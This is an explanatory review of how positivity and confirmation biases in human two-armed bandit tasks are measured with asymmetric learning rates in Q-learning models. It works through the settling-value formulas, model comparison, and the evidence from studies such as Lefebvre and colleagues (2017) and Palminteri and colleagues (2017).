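# Positivity and confirmation biases in two-armed bandit tasks: how they are measured with asymmetric learning rates, and how strong the evidence is

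## The two-armed bandit task and the learning model

In a two-armed bandit task, a person repeatedly chooses between two options that pay out with probabilities the person does not know. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the task to study how people learn from reward. In the models they fit to people's choices, outcomes that favour the chosen option usually appear to affect learning more than outcomes that count against it. *Positivity bias* means learning more from good surprises about the chosen option than from bad ones. *Confirmation bias* is the broader pattern of learning more from anything that supports the choice just made, including bad news about the option not chosen. Both biases are described in terms of learning rates, which are numbers in a mathematical model of the learner.

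### One session

Lefebvre, Lebreton and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioural and neural characterization of optimistic reinforcement learning*, ran a typical version of the task. On each trial, participants saw two abstract symbols, pressed a left or right button to pick one, and then found out whether it had won €0.50 or nothing. There were four fixed pairs of symbols, and each pair appeared 24 times, making 96 trials of about seven seconds each. The instructions told participants to collect as much money as they could and warned them that some symbols won more often than others, but gave no probabilities. Each symbol won either 25 or 75 per cent of the time. In two of the pairs, one symbol was better than the other; in the remaining two, the symbols were equally good or equally poor. Fifty people played this version, and another 35 played one in which the bad outcome was a loss of €0.50.

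Such a symbol is a Bernoulli option, meaning that it gives a good outcome with some probability and a bad one otherwise. The task is hard because single outcomes can be misleading. If a symbol has a 75 per cent chance of winning, someone who tries it four times will see two or fewer wins about a quarter of the time, and could reasonably conclude that it is not especially good.

Lefebvre and colleagues kept the probabilities stable throughout, but other studies change them during the task. *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* (Palminteri, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2017) mixed stable pairs (50/50 and 75/25) with a reversing pair, in which one symbol won 83 per cent of the time and the other 17 per cent for the first 12 trials, after which the two swapped. The gap was wider in the reversing pair so that people would settle on the better symbol before the swap. The simulated task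 in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* (2025) is longer, with 80 trials at 80 against 20 per cent and the swap after trial 40. Probabilities can also drift, taking a small random step on every trial, as in some of the simulations in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning* (Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz, 2022). Settling on the better symbol works well when the probabilities are stable, but when they reverse or drift, a person also has to be able to switch.

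Experimenters can also vary how much feedback participants see. Partial feedback shows only the outcome of the chosen option. Complete feedback adds counterfactual feedback, which is the outcome the participant would have had from the other option. Palminteri and colleagues ran one experiment of each kind, with 20 people in each and 192 trials per person. Their computer drew the two outcomes independently, so the symbols gave the same result on half of the trials in a 50/50 pair and on 37.5 per cent of them in a 75/25 pair. Participants therefore could not work out the second outcome from the first, and the counterfactual feedback gave them additional information.

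### Q-learning

The usual model of a learner in this task has one rule that updates an estimate of each option's value and another that turns the estimates into a choice. Wilson and Collins (2019) use it as a worked example for beginners in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, where they call it the Rescorla–Wagner model. Bandit researchers also call it Q-learning or the delta rule.

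Write 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one. The learner holds a *Q-value* for each option, which is the current estimate of what that option pays. After each outcome R, the estimate changes like this:

Q(t+1) = Q(t) + α(R − Q(t))

The term in brackets is the *prediction error*, the outcome minus the estimate. It is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The *learning rate* α, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that error added to the estimate.

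A learner with α = 0.2 might start at Q = 0.5, expecting to win half the time. A win gives a prediction error of 0.5, so Q rises by a fifth of that to 0.6. If a loss follows, the error is −0.6 and Q drops by 0.12 to 0.48, slightly below where it started. If the loss had come first, Q would have fallen to 0.4 and then risen to 0.52.

The order matters because recent outcomes weigh more. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* (Bruckner, Heekeren and Nassar, 2025) shows this by rewriting the equation as (1 − α) times the old estimate plus α times the new outcome. With α = 0.2, the latest outcome has a weight of 0.2, the one before it 0.16, the one before that 0.128, and so on. The starting value still has about a tenth of the weight after ten outcomes, and almost none after 24. With α = 0.8, the estimate changes much more after each outcome, so the same win and loss would move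 it from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.18.

Under partial feedback, the model updates only the chosen option's Q-value, and the other stays the same until the person picks that option. Under complete feedback, the model updates both Q-values on every trial.

The modeller chooses the starting value, which affects the sign of the first prediction error. Lefebvre and colleagues set it halfway between the two possible outcomes, at €0.25 when participants could win €0.50 or nothing and at zero when they could win or lose €0.50. They chose the midpoint because the instructions had ruled out any symbol that always won or always lost, and a training session had shown participants the average payoff. Wilson and Collins start at zero for simplicity. With outcomes of 1 and 0, an initial loss then produces a prediction error of 0 − 0 = 0, so the learner's estimate does not change.

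### From values to choices

A person who always took the option with the higher Q-value would never go back to check on the other one, and real participants do not behave so strictly. The *softmax* rule allows for this. For options A and B it gives

P(A) = exp(βQ(A)) / [exp(βQ(A)) + exp(βQ(B))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(Q(A) − Q(B))))

The second form shows that the two values affect choice only through their difference. The *inverse temperature* β sets how strictly choices follow that difference. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the higher-valued option approaches 1. If A's value is higher by 0.1 and β = 5, the exponent is −0.5 and the probability of choosing A is about 0.62. At β = 20, the same difference gives a probability of about 0.88.

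Here are four trials under partial feedback, with α = 0.2, β = 5 and both options starting at 0.5.

| Trial | Choice and outcome | Q(A) afterwards | Q(B) afterwards | Chance of choosing A next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, win | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 2 | A, loss | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 3 | B, loss | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 4 | A, win | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.72 |

With complete feedback, the values of A and B could have separated faster. If the participant had also seen B lose on the first trial, Q(B) would have fallen to 0.4 immediately, and the chance of choosing A again would have been 0.73.

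β depends on the units of the outcomes, so its values cannot be compared directly between experiments that use different units. A β of 5 makes choices more deterministic when outcomes are coded +1 and −1 than when they are coded 0.5 and 0. Some papers also use β for the temperature, which is the reciprocal of the inverse temperature used here. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz do this in their 2022 simulations, so a β of 0.1 there is an inverse temperature of 10 here.

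### Why one learning rate counts as unbiased

If an option wins 75 per cent of the time and the learner's estimate has reached 0.75, then with α = 0.2 a win raises the estimate by 0.05 and a loss lowers it by 0.15. Wins are three times as frequent as losses, so these changes cancel on average and the estimate stays close to 0.75. This works for any payout probability because α is the same after wins and losses. If α is instead 0.1 after losses and still 0.2 after wins, the estimate drifts above 0.75 and stays too high.

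The bandit studies use a learner with one fixed learning rate as the benchmark. Palminteri and colleagues write that standard models prescribe learning equally well from positive and negative outcomes, and the bandit studies call a systematic departure from this equality a bias.

A learner with one fixed learning rate is "unbiased" only in the limited sense that it treats wins and losses equally, and a fixed rate is not the best possible one. When probabilities are stable, the most accurate estimate is the plain average of all outcomes so far. A learner gets this average by lowering the rate with experience, so that the first outcome replaces the starting estimate, the second moves the estimate halfway toward the new outcome, and the third moves it a third of the way. Bruckner and colleagues add that the ideal rate should rise again when the environment changes. A person could therefore treat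 wins and losses equally and still depart from the fixed-rate model because their learning rate falls over time. Whether such a person might look biased when a researcher fits the wrong model is one of the harder questions about this evidence.

### The good news/bad news effect

Psychologists studied confirmation bias long before anyone looked for it in learning rates. *Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998), a standard review, defines it as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour beliefs a person already holds. A typical case is a doctor who forms a strong first impression of a patient and then overlooks the correct diagnosis. The term has a narrower meaning in the bandit literature, where the evidence confirms a choice the person made a second earlier between two symbols they have no feelings about.

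The more direct precedent is *The Good News-Bad News Effect* (Eil and Rao, 2011), in which people received feedback about their own intelligence and beauty. Those who got good news revised their beliefs roughly in line with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence. Those who got bad news gave it too little weight and revised their beliefs far less predictably. In a neutral control, the direction of the feedback made no difference. Whether the news agreed with what people already believed had no effect on its own.

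In the same year, Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, found a similar asymmetry in beliefs about the future. Nineteen people estimated their chances of experiencing 80 misfortunes, such as Alzheimer's disease and robbery. After each estimate they saw the average likelihood for someone living in similar circumstances, and in a second session they estimated everything again. The news was good if the average was lower than their estimate, as when someone who had put their risk of cancer at 40 per cent read that the average was 30, and bad if it was higher. People revised their estimates more after good news than after bad, and 15 of the 19 showed this difference. The size of the original error also predicted the size of the revision more strongly for good news (coefficient 0.72) than for bad (0.33). These coefficients are similar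 to learning rates, since each is roughly the share of an error that a person acts on. Poor memory for the bad news did not explain the gap, because participants recalled both kinds of figure equally well.

Later studies disagree about the finding. Shah and colleagues argued in 2016 that the design itself produced the asymmetry, and when they used pleasant events instead of misfortunes they found the opposite, pessimistic pattern. Marks and Baines (2017), in *Optimistic belief updating despite inclusion of positive life events*, replied that for the pleasant events in those experiments, unwelcome information differed from people's estimates by 13.6 percentage points on average and welcome information by only 7.3, and people revise more when the error is larger. With better-balanced figures, they found optimistic updating for pleasant events too. Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism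 where there is none*, then reported the same asymmetry for events that were neither good nor bad, where optimism cannot be the cause, but Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, failed to replicate that result. The belief task is probably a poor way to settle the question, because so much depends on which events an experimenter picks and how often they really happen.

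A bandit task avoids some of these problems. The experimenter sets the probabilities, the symbols mean nothing to the participant beforehand, and the good and bad outcomes are real and immediate. Lefebvre and colleagues also chose it in 2017 to test whether the good news/bad news effect is specific to abstract beliefs about one's own life or is one instance of a general asymmetry in learning from reward. If the asymmetry is general, people should also learn more from good surprises in a bandit task. In *The computational roots of positivity and confirmation biases in reinforcement learning*, Palminteri and Lebreton (2022) later argued firmly that it is general, citing asymmetric learning rates across many settings and in other species.

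In the belief task, participants typed in an estimate before and after seeing a figure, so the experimenter could calculate the revision by subtraction. A bandit session records only the symbols a person chose and the outcomes that followed, so researchers can't observe Q-values or learning rates directly. They infer the learning rates by finding the values of α and β under which the model would most probably have made the same choices as the person. The accuracy of these estimates depends on the model. If something other than learning also affects choices, such as a habit of sticking with the same symbol, a model that leaves it out can account for it only through α and β.

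## Measuring the two biases with separate learning rates

A model with a single learning rate cannot represent a bias, so researchers let the rate depend on the kind of surprise, fit the model to people's choices and compare the fitted rates. Under complete feedback, the model needs four rates, because a surprise can be good or bad and can concern either the chosen or the unchosen option.

### The four-rate model

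For the chosen option, Palminteri and colleagues define the prediction error as PEc = Rc − Qc and update the estimate like this:

Qc(t+1) = Qc(t) + αc+ · PEc, when PEc is positive

Qc(t+1) = Qc(t) + αc− · PEc, when PEc is negative

The same pair of rules updates the value of the unchosen option, with its own prediction error, PEu = Ru − Qu, and its own learning rates, αu+ and αu−. The softmax rule does not change, so the model has five free parameters: four learning rates and β.

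When outcomes are 1 and 0, the estimate Q lies between them, so a win is a good surprise and a loss is a bad one. Godara (2025), in *Bias or Optimality?*, writes the new estimate as Q + α+(1 − Q) after a win and Q − α−Q after a loss.

Each hypothesis about bias is a statement about which rates are larger.

| Hypothesis | Chosen option | Unchosen option |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | αc+ = αc− | αu+ = αu− |
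| Positivity bias | αc+ > αc− | no prediction |
| Valence bias | αc+ > αc− | αu+ > αu− |
| Confirmation bias | αc+ > αc− | αu− > αu+ |

Palminteri and colleagues sometimes use "positivity bias" for the valence pattern too, so readers have to check which pattern they mean. Partial feedback shows only the chosen option's outcome, so the learning rates in the right-hand column can't be estimated. An experiment with partial feedback can find that αc+ is greater than αc−, but it can't show whether people favour good news in general or only news that supports their choice.

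With complete feedback, the two biases produce different value gaps after one trial. Suppose a learner values A and B at 0.5 each, chooses A and sees both outcomes. The next table gives the gap Q(A) − Q(B) afterwards for three learners. One has all four learning rates at 0.2. Another has a valence bias, with a rate of 0.3 for wins and 0.1 for losses. The third has a confirmation bias, with a rate of 0.3 for a win by A or a loss by B, and 0.1 for a loss by A or a win by B.

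| A's outcome, B's outcome | Equal rates | Valence bias | Confirmation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| win, loss | +0.20 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| win, win | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| loss, loss | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| loss, win | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.10 |

If both options pay half the time, all four rows are equally likely. For the learner with a confirmation bias, the gap between the two estimates then moves 0.10 in A's favour on average, only because the learner chose A. The learner with a valence bias becomes too optimistic about both options by the same amount, so the gap stays at zero on average.

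### Where the estimate settles

Suppose a learner keeps choosing an option that wins with probability p. The estimate rises by α+(1 − Q) with probability p and falls by α−Q with probability 1 − p, so the average change per trial is

pα+(1 − Q) − (1 − p)α−Q

The estimate stops drifting where this equals zero. Solving for Q gives the settling value:

Q* = α+p / (α+p + α−(1 − p))

With equal rates, α cancels and Q* = p, the true payout probability. With α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1, the learned value of an option that wins 50 per cent of the time settles at 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05) = 0.75. An option that wins 75 per cent of the time settles at 0.9, and one that wins 25 per cent settles at 0.5, the value a learner with equal rates would give an option that wins half the time.

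The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

Q* / (1 − Q*) = (α+ / α−) × p / (1 − p)

When α+ is three times α−, the learner's average estimate settles at a value that triples the true odds of winning. For an arm that wins half the time, that value is 0.75. Only the ratio of the two rates affects the settling value. Their size determines how fast the estimate gets there and how much it moves around afterwards. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, the average distance from 0.75 shrinks by a fifth with every choice. With rates of 0.03 and 0.01, it shrinks by only 2 per cent per choice, so after 24 trials the learner has covered less than 40 per cent of it on average. The estimate also keeps moving after it reaches 0.75, where a win takes the first learner to 0.825 and a loss takes it to 0.675.

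For an unchosen option under complete feedback, the same formula applies with αu+ and αu− in place of the chosen rates. A confirmation bias makes αu− larger than αu+. With αu+ = 0.1 and αu− = 0.3, for example, the learned value of a 50 per cent option that the learner never picks settles at 0.25. Two identical options therefore end up at 0.75 and 0.25 if the learner always chooses the same one. Both would settle at 0.75 with a valence bias and at 0.5 with equal rates.

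### Why the learner sticks to one option

With β = 5, a gap of 0.5 between the estimates gives a 92 per cent chance of choosing the favoured option. The learner would still sometimes pick the other option, which narrows the gap. If it chooses A on 80 per cent of trials, the estimates average about 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B. The softmax rule turns that gap of 0.3 into an 82 per cent chance of choosing A, so the preference sustains itself even though A is no better than B. With equal rates, a lucky run can still create a preference, but it fades because both estimates drift back to 0.5 whichever option the learner picks.

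Under partial feedback the mechanism is slightly different, because the unchosen option's estimate does not change. Suppose a learner has rates of 0.3 for positive and 0.1 for negative prediction errors, and values A at 0.75 and B at 0.5. A has to lose four times in a row before its estimate drops below B's. With both rates at 0.2, two losses in a row are enough.

Sugawara and Katahira (2021), in *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning*, also attribute the repetition to unequal learning rates, which give more weight to outcomes that reinforce a choice and less to those that count against it. This is why experimenters include pairs of equally good symbols. A bias should produce a strong preference for one symbol in such a pair, but so should a simple habit of repeating choices.

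When one option is better, the distortion usually exaggerates its advantage. In a 75/25 pair, a learner with a confirmation bias who always chooses the better symbol would value the two at 0.9 and 0.1. In simulations, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022) also found that, on average, confirmation bias raised the estimate of the better option and lowered that of the worse one.

### Two measures of size

The simplest measure of a bias is the plain difference between the rates. Under partial feedback this is αc+ − αc−. With all four rates, Sugawara and Katahira average the two that support the choice and subtract the average of the two that count against it:

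(αc+ + αu−)/2 − (αc− + αu+)/2

A learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 and a learner with rates of 0.9 and 0.7 both have a difference of 0.2, but the distortion is much milder in the second. Its estimate for a 50 per cent option would settle at about 0.56, compared with 0.75 for the first learner.

The normalised index corrects for this by dividing by the total amount of learning. Under partial feedback it is (αc+ − αc−) / (αc+ + αc−), and with four rates it is

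(αc+ − αc− − αu+ + αu−) / (αc+ + αc− + αu+ + αu−)

The index runs from −1 to 1. It is 0.5 for the learner with rates of 0.3 and 0.1 and 0.125 for the learner with rates of 0.9 and 0.7. It is zero for a learner with a pure valence bias, because the two halves cancel. Under partial feedback, the estimate for a 50 per cent option that the learner always chooses settles at (1 + index)/2, so an index of 0.5 gives an estimate of 0.75.

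The normalized index is unstable when the learning rates are small. Someone with fitted rates of 0.02 and 0 has an index of 1, the largest possible, despite hardly learning at all. Vidal-Perez, Dolan and Moran, in *Learning asymmetry or perseveration?*, report both measures for ten experiments, and in some of them the bias is significant on only one measure. Such a finding is weaker evidence than one that holds on both.

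The four-rate index printed in Palminteri and colleagues' paper has a different sign in its last bracket, probably because of a misprint. Its numerator is (αc+ − αc−) − (αu+ + αu−). With that formula, a learner with a confirmation bias and rates of 0.3 and 0.1 would score −0.25, and a score above zero would require αc+ to be larger than the other three rates combined. But the paper reports averages of 0.72 for the more biased half of its participants and 0.36 for the less biased half, in an experiment where the rates for chosen and unchosen options were about equal overall. Those averages fit the index with the corrected sign.

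### Estimating the rates from choices

To test one set of values for the learning rates and β, researchers compute the probability that the softmax rule gives to a person's first choice. They then update the Q-values with the outcome the person saw, compute the probability of the second choice, and continue to the end of the session. The product of these probabilities is the *likelihood* of those parameter values.

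For example, a participant might choose A and win, choose A and lose, choose B and lose, and then choose A again. With one learning rate of 0.2, β = 5 and both options starting at 0.5, the probabilities of the four choices are 0.50, 0.62, 0.52 and 0.60, and their product, the likelihood, is about 0.098. With α+ = 0.3 and α− = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.50, 0.68, 0.40 and 0.66, and the likelihood is about 0.089. Equal rates fit slightly better because the participant left A after a single loss, which a learner with a positivity bias is less likely to do. Such a small difference means very little, so experiments need many trials.

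The product becomes tiny over a whole session, so researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A computer then searches for the parameters that make this total as high as possible, which is called *maximum likelihood* estimation. The search can settle on a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so Vidal-Perez and colleagues ran it five times per person from random starting points. They also kept the learning rates between 0 and 1 and β between 0 and 15.

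Maximum likelihood can give extreme estimates when there is little data. If a person always chose the option with the higher Q-value, the likelihood would keep improving as β increased without limit. A common remedy is to add a *prior*, a distribution describing which parameter values are plausible before seeing the data, and maximise the likelihood multiplied by the prior. This is called maximum a posteriori estimation. Palminteri and colleagues gave every learning rate the same nearly flat prior, which falls away only close to 0 and 1, so the prior did not favour one learning rate over another. Their prior for β discouraged very large values. They used the maximum a posteriori estimates to compare learning rates, and maximum likelihood to compare models. A narrow prior can distort the estimates, however, particularly in a model that also includes a habit of repeating choices.

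Maximum likelihood estimates are also guaranteed to be free of systematic error only as the number of trials becomes very large. Vidal-Perez and colleagues point out that bandit experiments usually have 200 to 400 trials per person, which may be far too few.

*Parameter recovery* checks whether a method works with the amount of data an experiment has. The researcher simulates choices from a learner with known parameters, fits the model to them and compares the estimates with the true values. Palminteri and colleagues simulated 100 experiments, using the parameters they had estimated from their participants. The correlations between true and recovered values ranged from 0.70 to 0.89. They also simulated learners with and without biases and recovered the correct pattern in each case.

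Recovery can fail for a single parameter. *Modeling changes in probabilistic reinforcement learning during adolescence* (2021) reports that the fitted rate for negative prediction errors was very small and could not be recovered, so the researchers added a version of the model with that rate fixed at zero.

A good correlation in a recovery test shows that people with high true rates get high estimates, but the estimates could still all be too high or too low. This matters for claims about bias because they depend on the difference between two estimates, and a small shift in one of them can create or remove that difference.

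### Five versions of the model

Instead of fitting four rates and testing whether they differ, researchers can fit simpler models that force some of them to be equal. Each simpler model then states a hypothesis about what makes learning rates differ. Palminteri and colleagues compared these five:

| Model | Rates forced to be equal | Free parameters, including β | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | none | 5 | All four kinds of surprise may count differently |
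| Information | αc+ = αc−; αu+ = αu− | 3 | Only whether the option was chosen matters |
| Valence | αc+ = αu+; αc− = αu− | 3 | Only whether the news is good or bad matters |
| Confirmation | αc+ = αu−; αc− = αu+ | 3 | Only whether the news supports the choice matters |
| One | all four | 2 | Every surprise counts the same |

They also tried a model with a parameter for repeating the previous choice regardless of its outcome.

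The Full model can never have a lower maximum likelihood than the other four, because it can imitate each of them by setting its rates equal. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) corrects for this advantage by charging for every parameter:

BIC = k ln(n) − 2 ln(L)

Here k is the number of parameters, n is the number of choices and L is the highest likelihood the model reaches. With the 192 choices in Palminteri and colleagues' experiments, each parameter adds about 5.3 points, so the Full model's two extra parameters must improve the fit by more than 10.5 points for it to beat a model with two learning rates. The winning Confirmation model averaged 155, compared with 266 for a model that gives every choice a probability of 0.5.

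The Confirmation model can fit best even when there is no confirmation bias. It uses one learning rate for outcomes that support the choice and another for outcomes that count against it, but does not require the first to be larger. It would fit a group of people who learned mainly from evidence against their choices equally well. Model comparison shows which distinction between outcomes matters, and the fitted rates show the direction of the bias. The model is also stricter than the definition of confirmation bias, because it forces αc+ to equal αu−. Someone with αc+ = 0.5, αc− = 0.2, αu+ = 0.1 and αu− = 0.2 has a confirmation bias but does not fit the model exactly.

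Under partial feedback, only αc+ and αc− remain, so the Valence and Confirmation models become the same two-rate model, and the Information and One models become the same one-rate model.

### Choices that shift the estimates

A wrong assumption about the starting Q-value can make an unbiased person look biased. Suppose a person learns from wins and losses at the same rate, 0.4, and starts with a Q-value of 0.2, but the modeller assumes 0.5. The person's first win raises their estimate by 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. The model's prediction error is only 0.5, so it needs a learning rate of 0.64 to produce the same change. A first loss lowers the person's estimate by 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, which the model needs a rate of 0.16 to match. The person therefore appears to have a strong positivity bias.

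This example exaggerates the problem, because the starting value matters less with every trial. To see how much of the problem remains over a whole experiment, Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, simulated 1,050 datasets of 30 learners each, with starting values from 0 to 1 and various combinations of learning rates. A fitted model that always started at 0.5 overestimated αc+ − αc− for learners who had started lower and underestimated it for those who had started higher. A model that also estimated the starting value recovered the true rates.

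They then fitted both models to people's choices between pairs of symbols with fixed probabilities. With the starting value fixed at the midpoint, the two learning rates did not differ significantly. When they fitted a starting value for each person, the rate for bad surprises was significantly larger, which is the opposite of a positivity bias. The fitted starting values were low, averaging 0.17 where outcomes were 0 or 1. In the version where people could win money, the two models' estimates of each learning rate correlated at about 0.94 or higher, even though the models led to different conclusions about bias.

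Ni and colleagues' result is a serious warning for studies that assume a midpoint starting value, but it doesn't show that those studies were wrong. In the 2017 experiments on optimistic reinforcement learning, the training session makes a midpoint start more plausible. A low starting value can produce behaviour much like a positivity bias. Under partial feedback, a symbol that has won once has a higher value than one the person has never tried, so the person tends to keep choosing it. Low starting values and unequal learning rates are probably rival explanations for some of the same repeated choices.

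The coding of outcomes matters little compared with the starting value. Palminteri and colleagues coded a win as +1 and a loss as −1, and started Q-values at 0. Lefebvre and colleagues' 2022 simulations used 1 and 0, and started at 0.5. The two set-ups are equivalent, since doubling a Q-value from the second and subtracting 1 gives the corresponding value in the first. This conversion doubles the differences between Q-values, so β has to halve to give the same choices, but the learning rates stay the same. The coding causes a problem if a modeller changes it but leaves the starting value at 0, which means expecting to win half the time when outcomes are +1 and −1, but never when they are 1 and 0. The coding can also have a small effect through the prior on β, because the same prior favours different behaviour when β is on a different scale.

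The learning rates also trade off against β. A person whose choices respond strongly to outcomes might have a high learning rate or a high β, and a short run of choices hardly distinguishes the two. If both options start with a value of 0.5, a learner with α = 0.2 and β = 5 has a 62 per cent chance of repeating a choice after one win, and so does a learner with α = 0.1 and β = 10. After a second win, the chances are 71 and 72 per cent. Their choices differ clearly only over longer sequences, because the learner with the higher α forgets old outcomes faster.

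The trade-off between β and the learning rates affects the plain difference more than the normalised index. If the fitting procedure overestimates β and halves both learning rates to compensate, rates of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.15 and 0.05, so the plain difference drops from 0.2 to 0.1 while the index stays at 0.5. Palminteri and colleagues checked for the trade-off in their own data and found no correlation between fitted parameters that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. β also did not differ significantly between participants with large and small biases in either experiment, but each experiment had 20 participants, so a moderate difference could easily have been missed.

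## Learning when only the chosen option's outcome is shown

The best-known evidence for a positivity bias under partial feedback comes from two experiments by Lefebvre and colleagues. In one, 50 people did the task in a brain scanner and could win money or nothing. They were healthy controls from an older clinical study, and they believed they were playing for real money, although everyone received a flat €80. In the other, 35 people did the task outside the scanner and could also lose money. They were paid what they earned plus a fixed amount.

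Two learning rates described the choices better than one in both experiments, lowering the average BIC from 99.4 to 93.6 in the first and from 97.6 to 89.8 in the second. αc+ and αc− averaged 0.36 and 0.22 in the first experiment, and 0.45 and 0.18 in the second. Someone with the first pair of rates who kept choosing a symbol that wins half the time would come to value it at about 0.62, and someone with the second pair would value it at about 0.71.

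The second experiment addressed the objection that people in the first might have ignored winning nothing because it is only mildly bad, and that they would not ignore a real loss. In that case, the gap between the learning rates should have shrunk when bad outcomes cost money. If anything, the gap was larger, though the difference between the experiments was not significant.

### Half the people, most of the effect

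In Lefebvre and colleagues' first experiment, the model with two learning rates had the better BIC for 25 people and the model with one rate did for the other 25, a split that the averages don't show. The two groups differed in several ways.

| First experiment | Two rates fit better (25 people) | One rate fits better (25 people) |
|---|---|---|
| αc+ | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| αc− | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Temperature (lower means stricter choices) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
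| Choices of the better symbol, 25/75 pairs | 78% | 74% |
| Share of the more-chosen symbol, 25/25 pair | 73% | 62% |

The asymmetric learners stood out because they learned almost nothing from bad surprises. They did not learn unusually fast from good ones, and their αc+ was lower than the other group's, though not significantly so. If a symbol is valued at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, one win lifts its value to about 0.64 with the asymmetric group's average rates, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring it back below 0.5. With the other group's rates, a win lifts it to about 0.73 and a single loss then takes it down to 0.43. If a learner always chose a symbol that wins a quarter of the time, the symbol's value would settle at 0.69 with the asymmetric group's rates and at 0.27 with the other group's.

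This explains the last row of the table. In the 25/25 pair there is nothing to gain by preferring either symbol, yet the asymmetric learners picked their favourite on nearly three quarters of trials. Someone choosing at random 24 times would pick their more frequent choice about 58 per cent of the time on average, because the split is rarely even. The unbiased group was only a little above that. The two-rate model, simulated with each person's fitted parameters, gave shares of 69 per cent for the asymmetric group and 59 per cent for the unbiased group. The one-rate model gave 59 and 58, so it did not reproduce the difference between the groups. In the second experiment the shares were 74 and 62 per cent.

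However, the preference cannot be credited entirely to the learning rates. The asymmetric learners also had a much lower temperature, which makes people choose the option they value more highly more consistently. Across the 50 people, the strength of the preference correlated more closely with temperature (0.63 in absolute value) than with the normalised index of bias (0.48). For this reason, Lefebvre and colleagues advise care in interpreting the absolute size of the learning rates, although their parameter recovery test could separate the effects of learning rates and temperature. A habit of repeating choices could also produce such a preference.

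People are placed in the asymmetric group because unequal learning rates improve their fit, so the gap between the rates within that group is bound to be large, and probably larger than the true one. The grouping does not determine the direction of the gap, though, because people who learned mainly from bad surprises would also have been placed in this group. On average, its members learned much more from good surprises.

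Across both experiments, a clustering algorithm divided the 85 people into two groups that largely matched the split by BIC. Using two learning rates instead of one improved the BIC by an average of 15.7 points in the first group (45 people) and worsened it by 3.6 in the second (40 people). With 96 trials, the BIC penalty for an extra parameter is 4.6 points, so in the second group the extra rate improved the raw fit by only about one point, roughly what fitting noise would give. The average bias in these experiments therefore combines a strong asymmetry in about half the people with little or none in the rest.

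### Signals in the reward circuitry

Lefebvre and colleagues used the scanner data as a check that did not depend on choices alone. They computed each person's prediction error on every trial from the fitted model and looked for brain regions whose activity rose and fell with it when the outcome appeared. The regions they found included the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that responds to reward, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, on the inner underside of the frontal lobes. In both regions, the prediction-error signal was stronger in the asymmetric learners. Its strength correlated with the normalised index (0.43 in the striatum and 0.32 in the prefrontal region) but not significantly with temperature.

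At the moment of choice, activity in other regions tracked the value of the chosen symbol, and this tracking did not differ between the groups. The groups seem to differ in how they respond to outcomes.

The scans are less informative about the cause. Every win in this task was also a positive prediction error, so, as the researchers point out, the stronger signal could be a stronger response to money itself. It is also unclear why people who barely learn from bad surprises should have a stronger signal overall, since the analysis fitted one slope to good and bad surprises together.

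### Earlier work on dopamine

Researchers used separate learning rates before anyone looked for a general positivity bias. They were mostly interested in dopamine, a chemical messenger released by neurons that fire more when an outcome exceeds expectations. If dopamine signals good outcomes, drugs or genes that affect it might change learning from good outcomes but not from bad ones.

A common test was the probabilistic selection task, described in *Effects of dopamine on reinforcement learning and consolidation in Parkinson’s disease*. Participants choose between two Japanese characters, then read "Correct" or "Incorrect". There are three pairs, in which the better character is correct 80, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. A person who keeps choosing the 80 per cent character may have learned that it is good, that its partner is bad, or both. New pairings of the same characters at the end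 of the task help to separate these possibilities by showing whether the person seeks out the best character or avoids the worst.

In *Genetic triple dissociation reveals multiple roles for dopamine in reinforcement learning*, Frank, Moustafa and colleagues (2007) found that a variant of a gene associated with dopamine function in the striatum predicted relatively better learning from reward. They concluded that separate dopamine mechanisms contribute to learning from reward and to avoidance. The study examined which people learn more from which kind of outcome, not whether the two learning rates differ on average.

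*Dissociable Effects of Dopamine and Serotonin on Reversal Learning* (den Ouden, Daw and colleagues, 2013) used the same two-rate model in a much larger experiment. Nearly 700 people completed 80 trials with happy and unhappy faces as feedback. One symbol earned a happy face 70 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent, and these odds swapped after trial 40. The median learning rate was 0.73 after reward and 0.63 after punishment. The gap is in the same direction as in the 2017 experiments but proportionally smaller, and people varied widely (the middle half ranged from 0.36 to 0.93 for reward and from 0.25 to 0.84 for punishment). The researchers were looking for genetic differences and found none in either rate.

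den Ouden and colleagues also found that another model fitted better. In it, past experience gains weight as it accumulates, which works much like a learning rate that falls over time. That makes their medians a weak basis for any claim about positivity, because they come from the losing model. *Learning From Success or Failure?* (2020) shows how much can hang on this choice: among 225 people, the rate for good surprises was clearly larger when the model kept both rates constant, and the difference vanished when the rates could vary over time.

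### Studies that found the opposite

Gershman (2015), in *Do Learning Rates Adapt to the Distribution of Rewards?*, tested the theoretical prediction that learners should have a higher learning rate for bad surprises when rewards are common, and a higher one for good surprises when rewards are rare. Across a series of experiments, the average reward rate made little difference. Learning rates were generally higher for bad surprises, which he suggested might reflect risk aversion.

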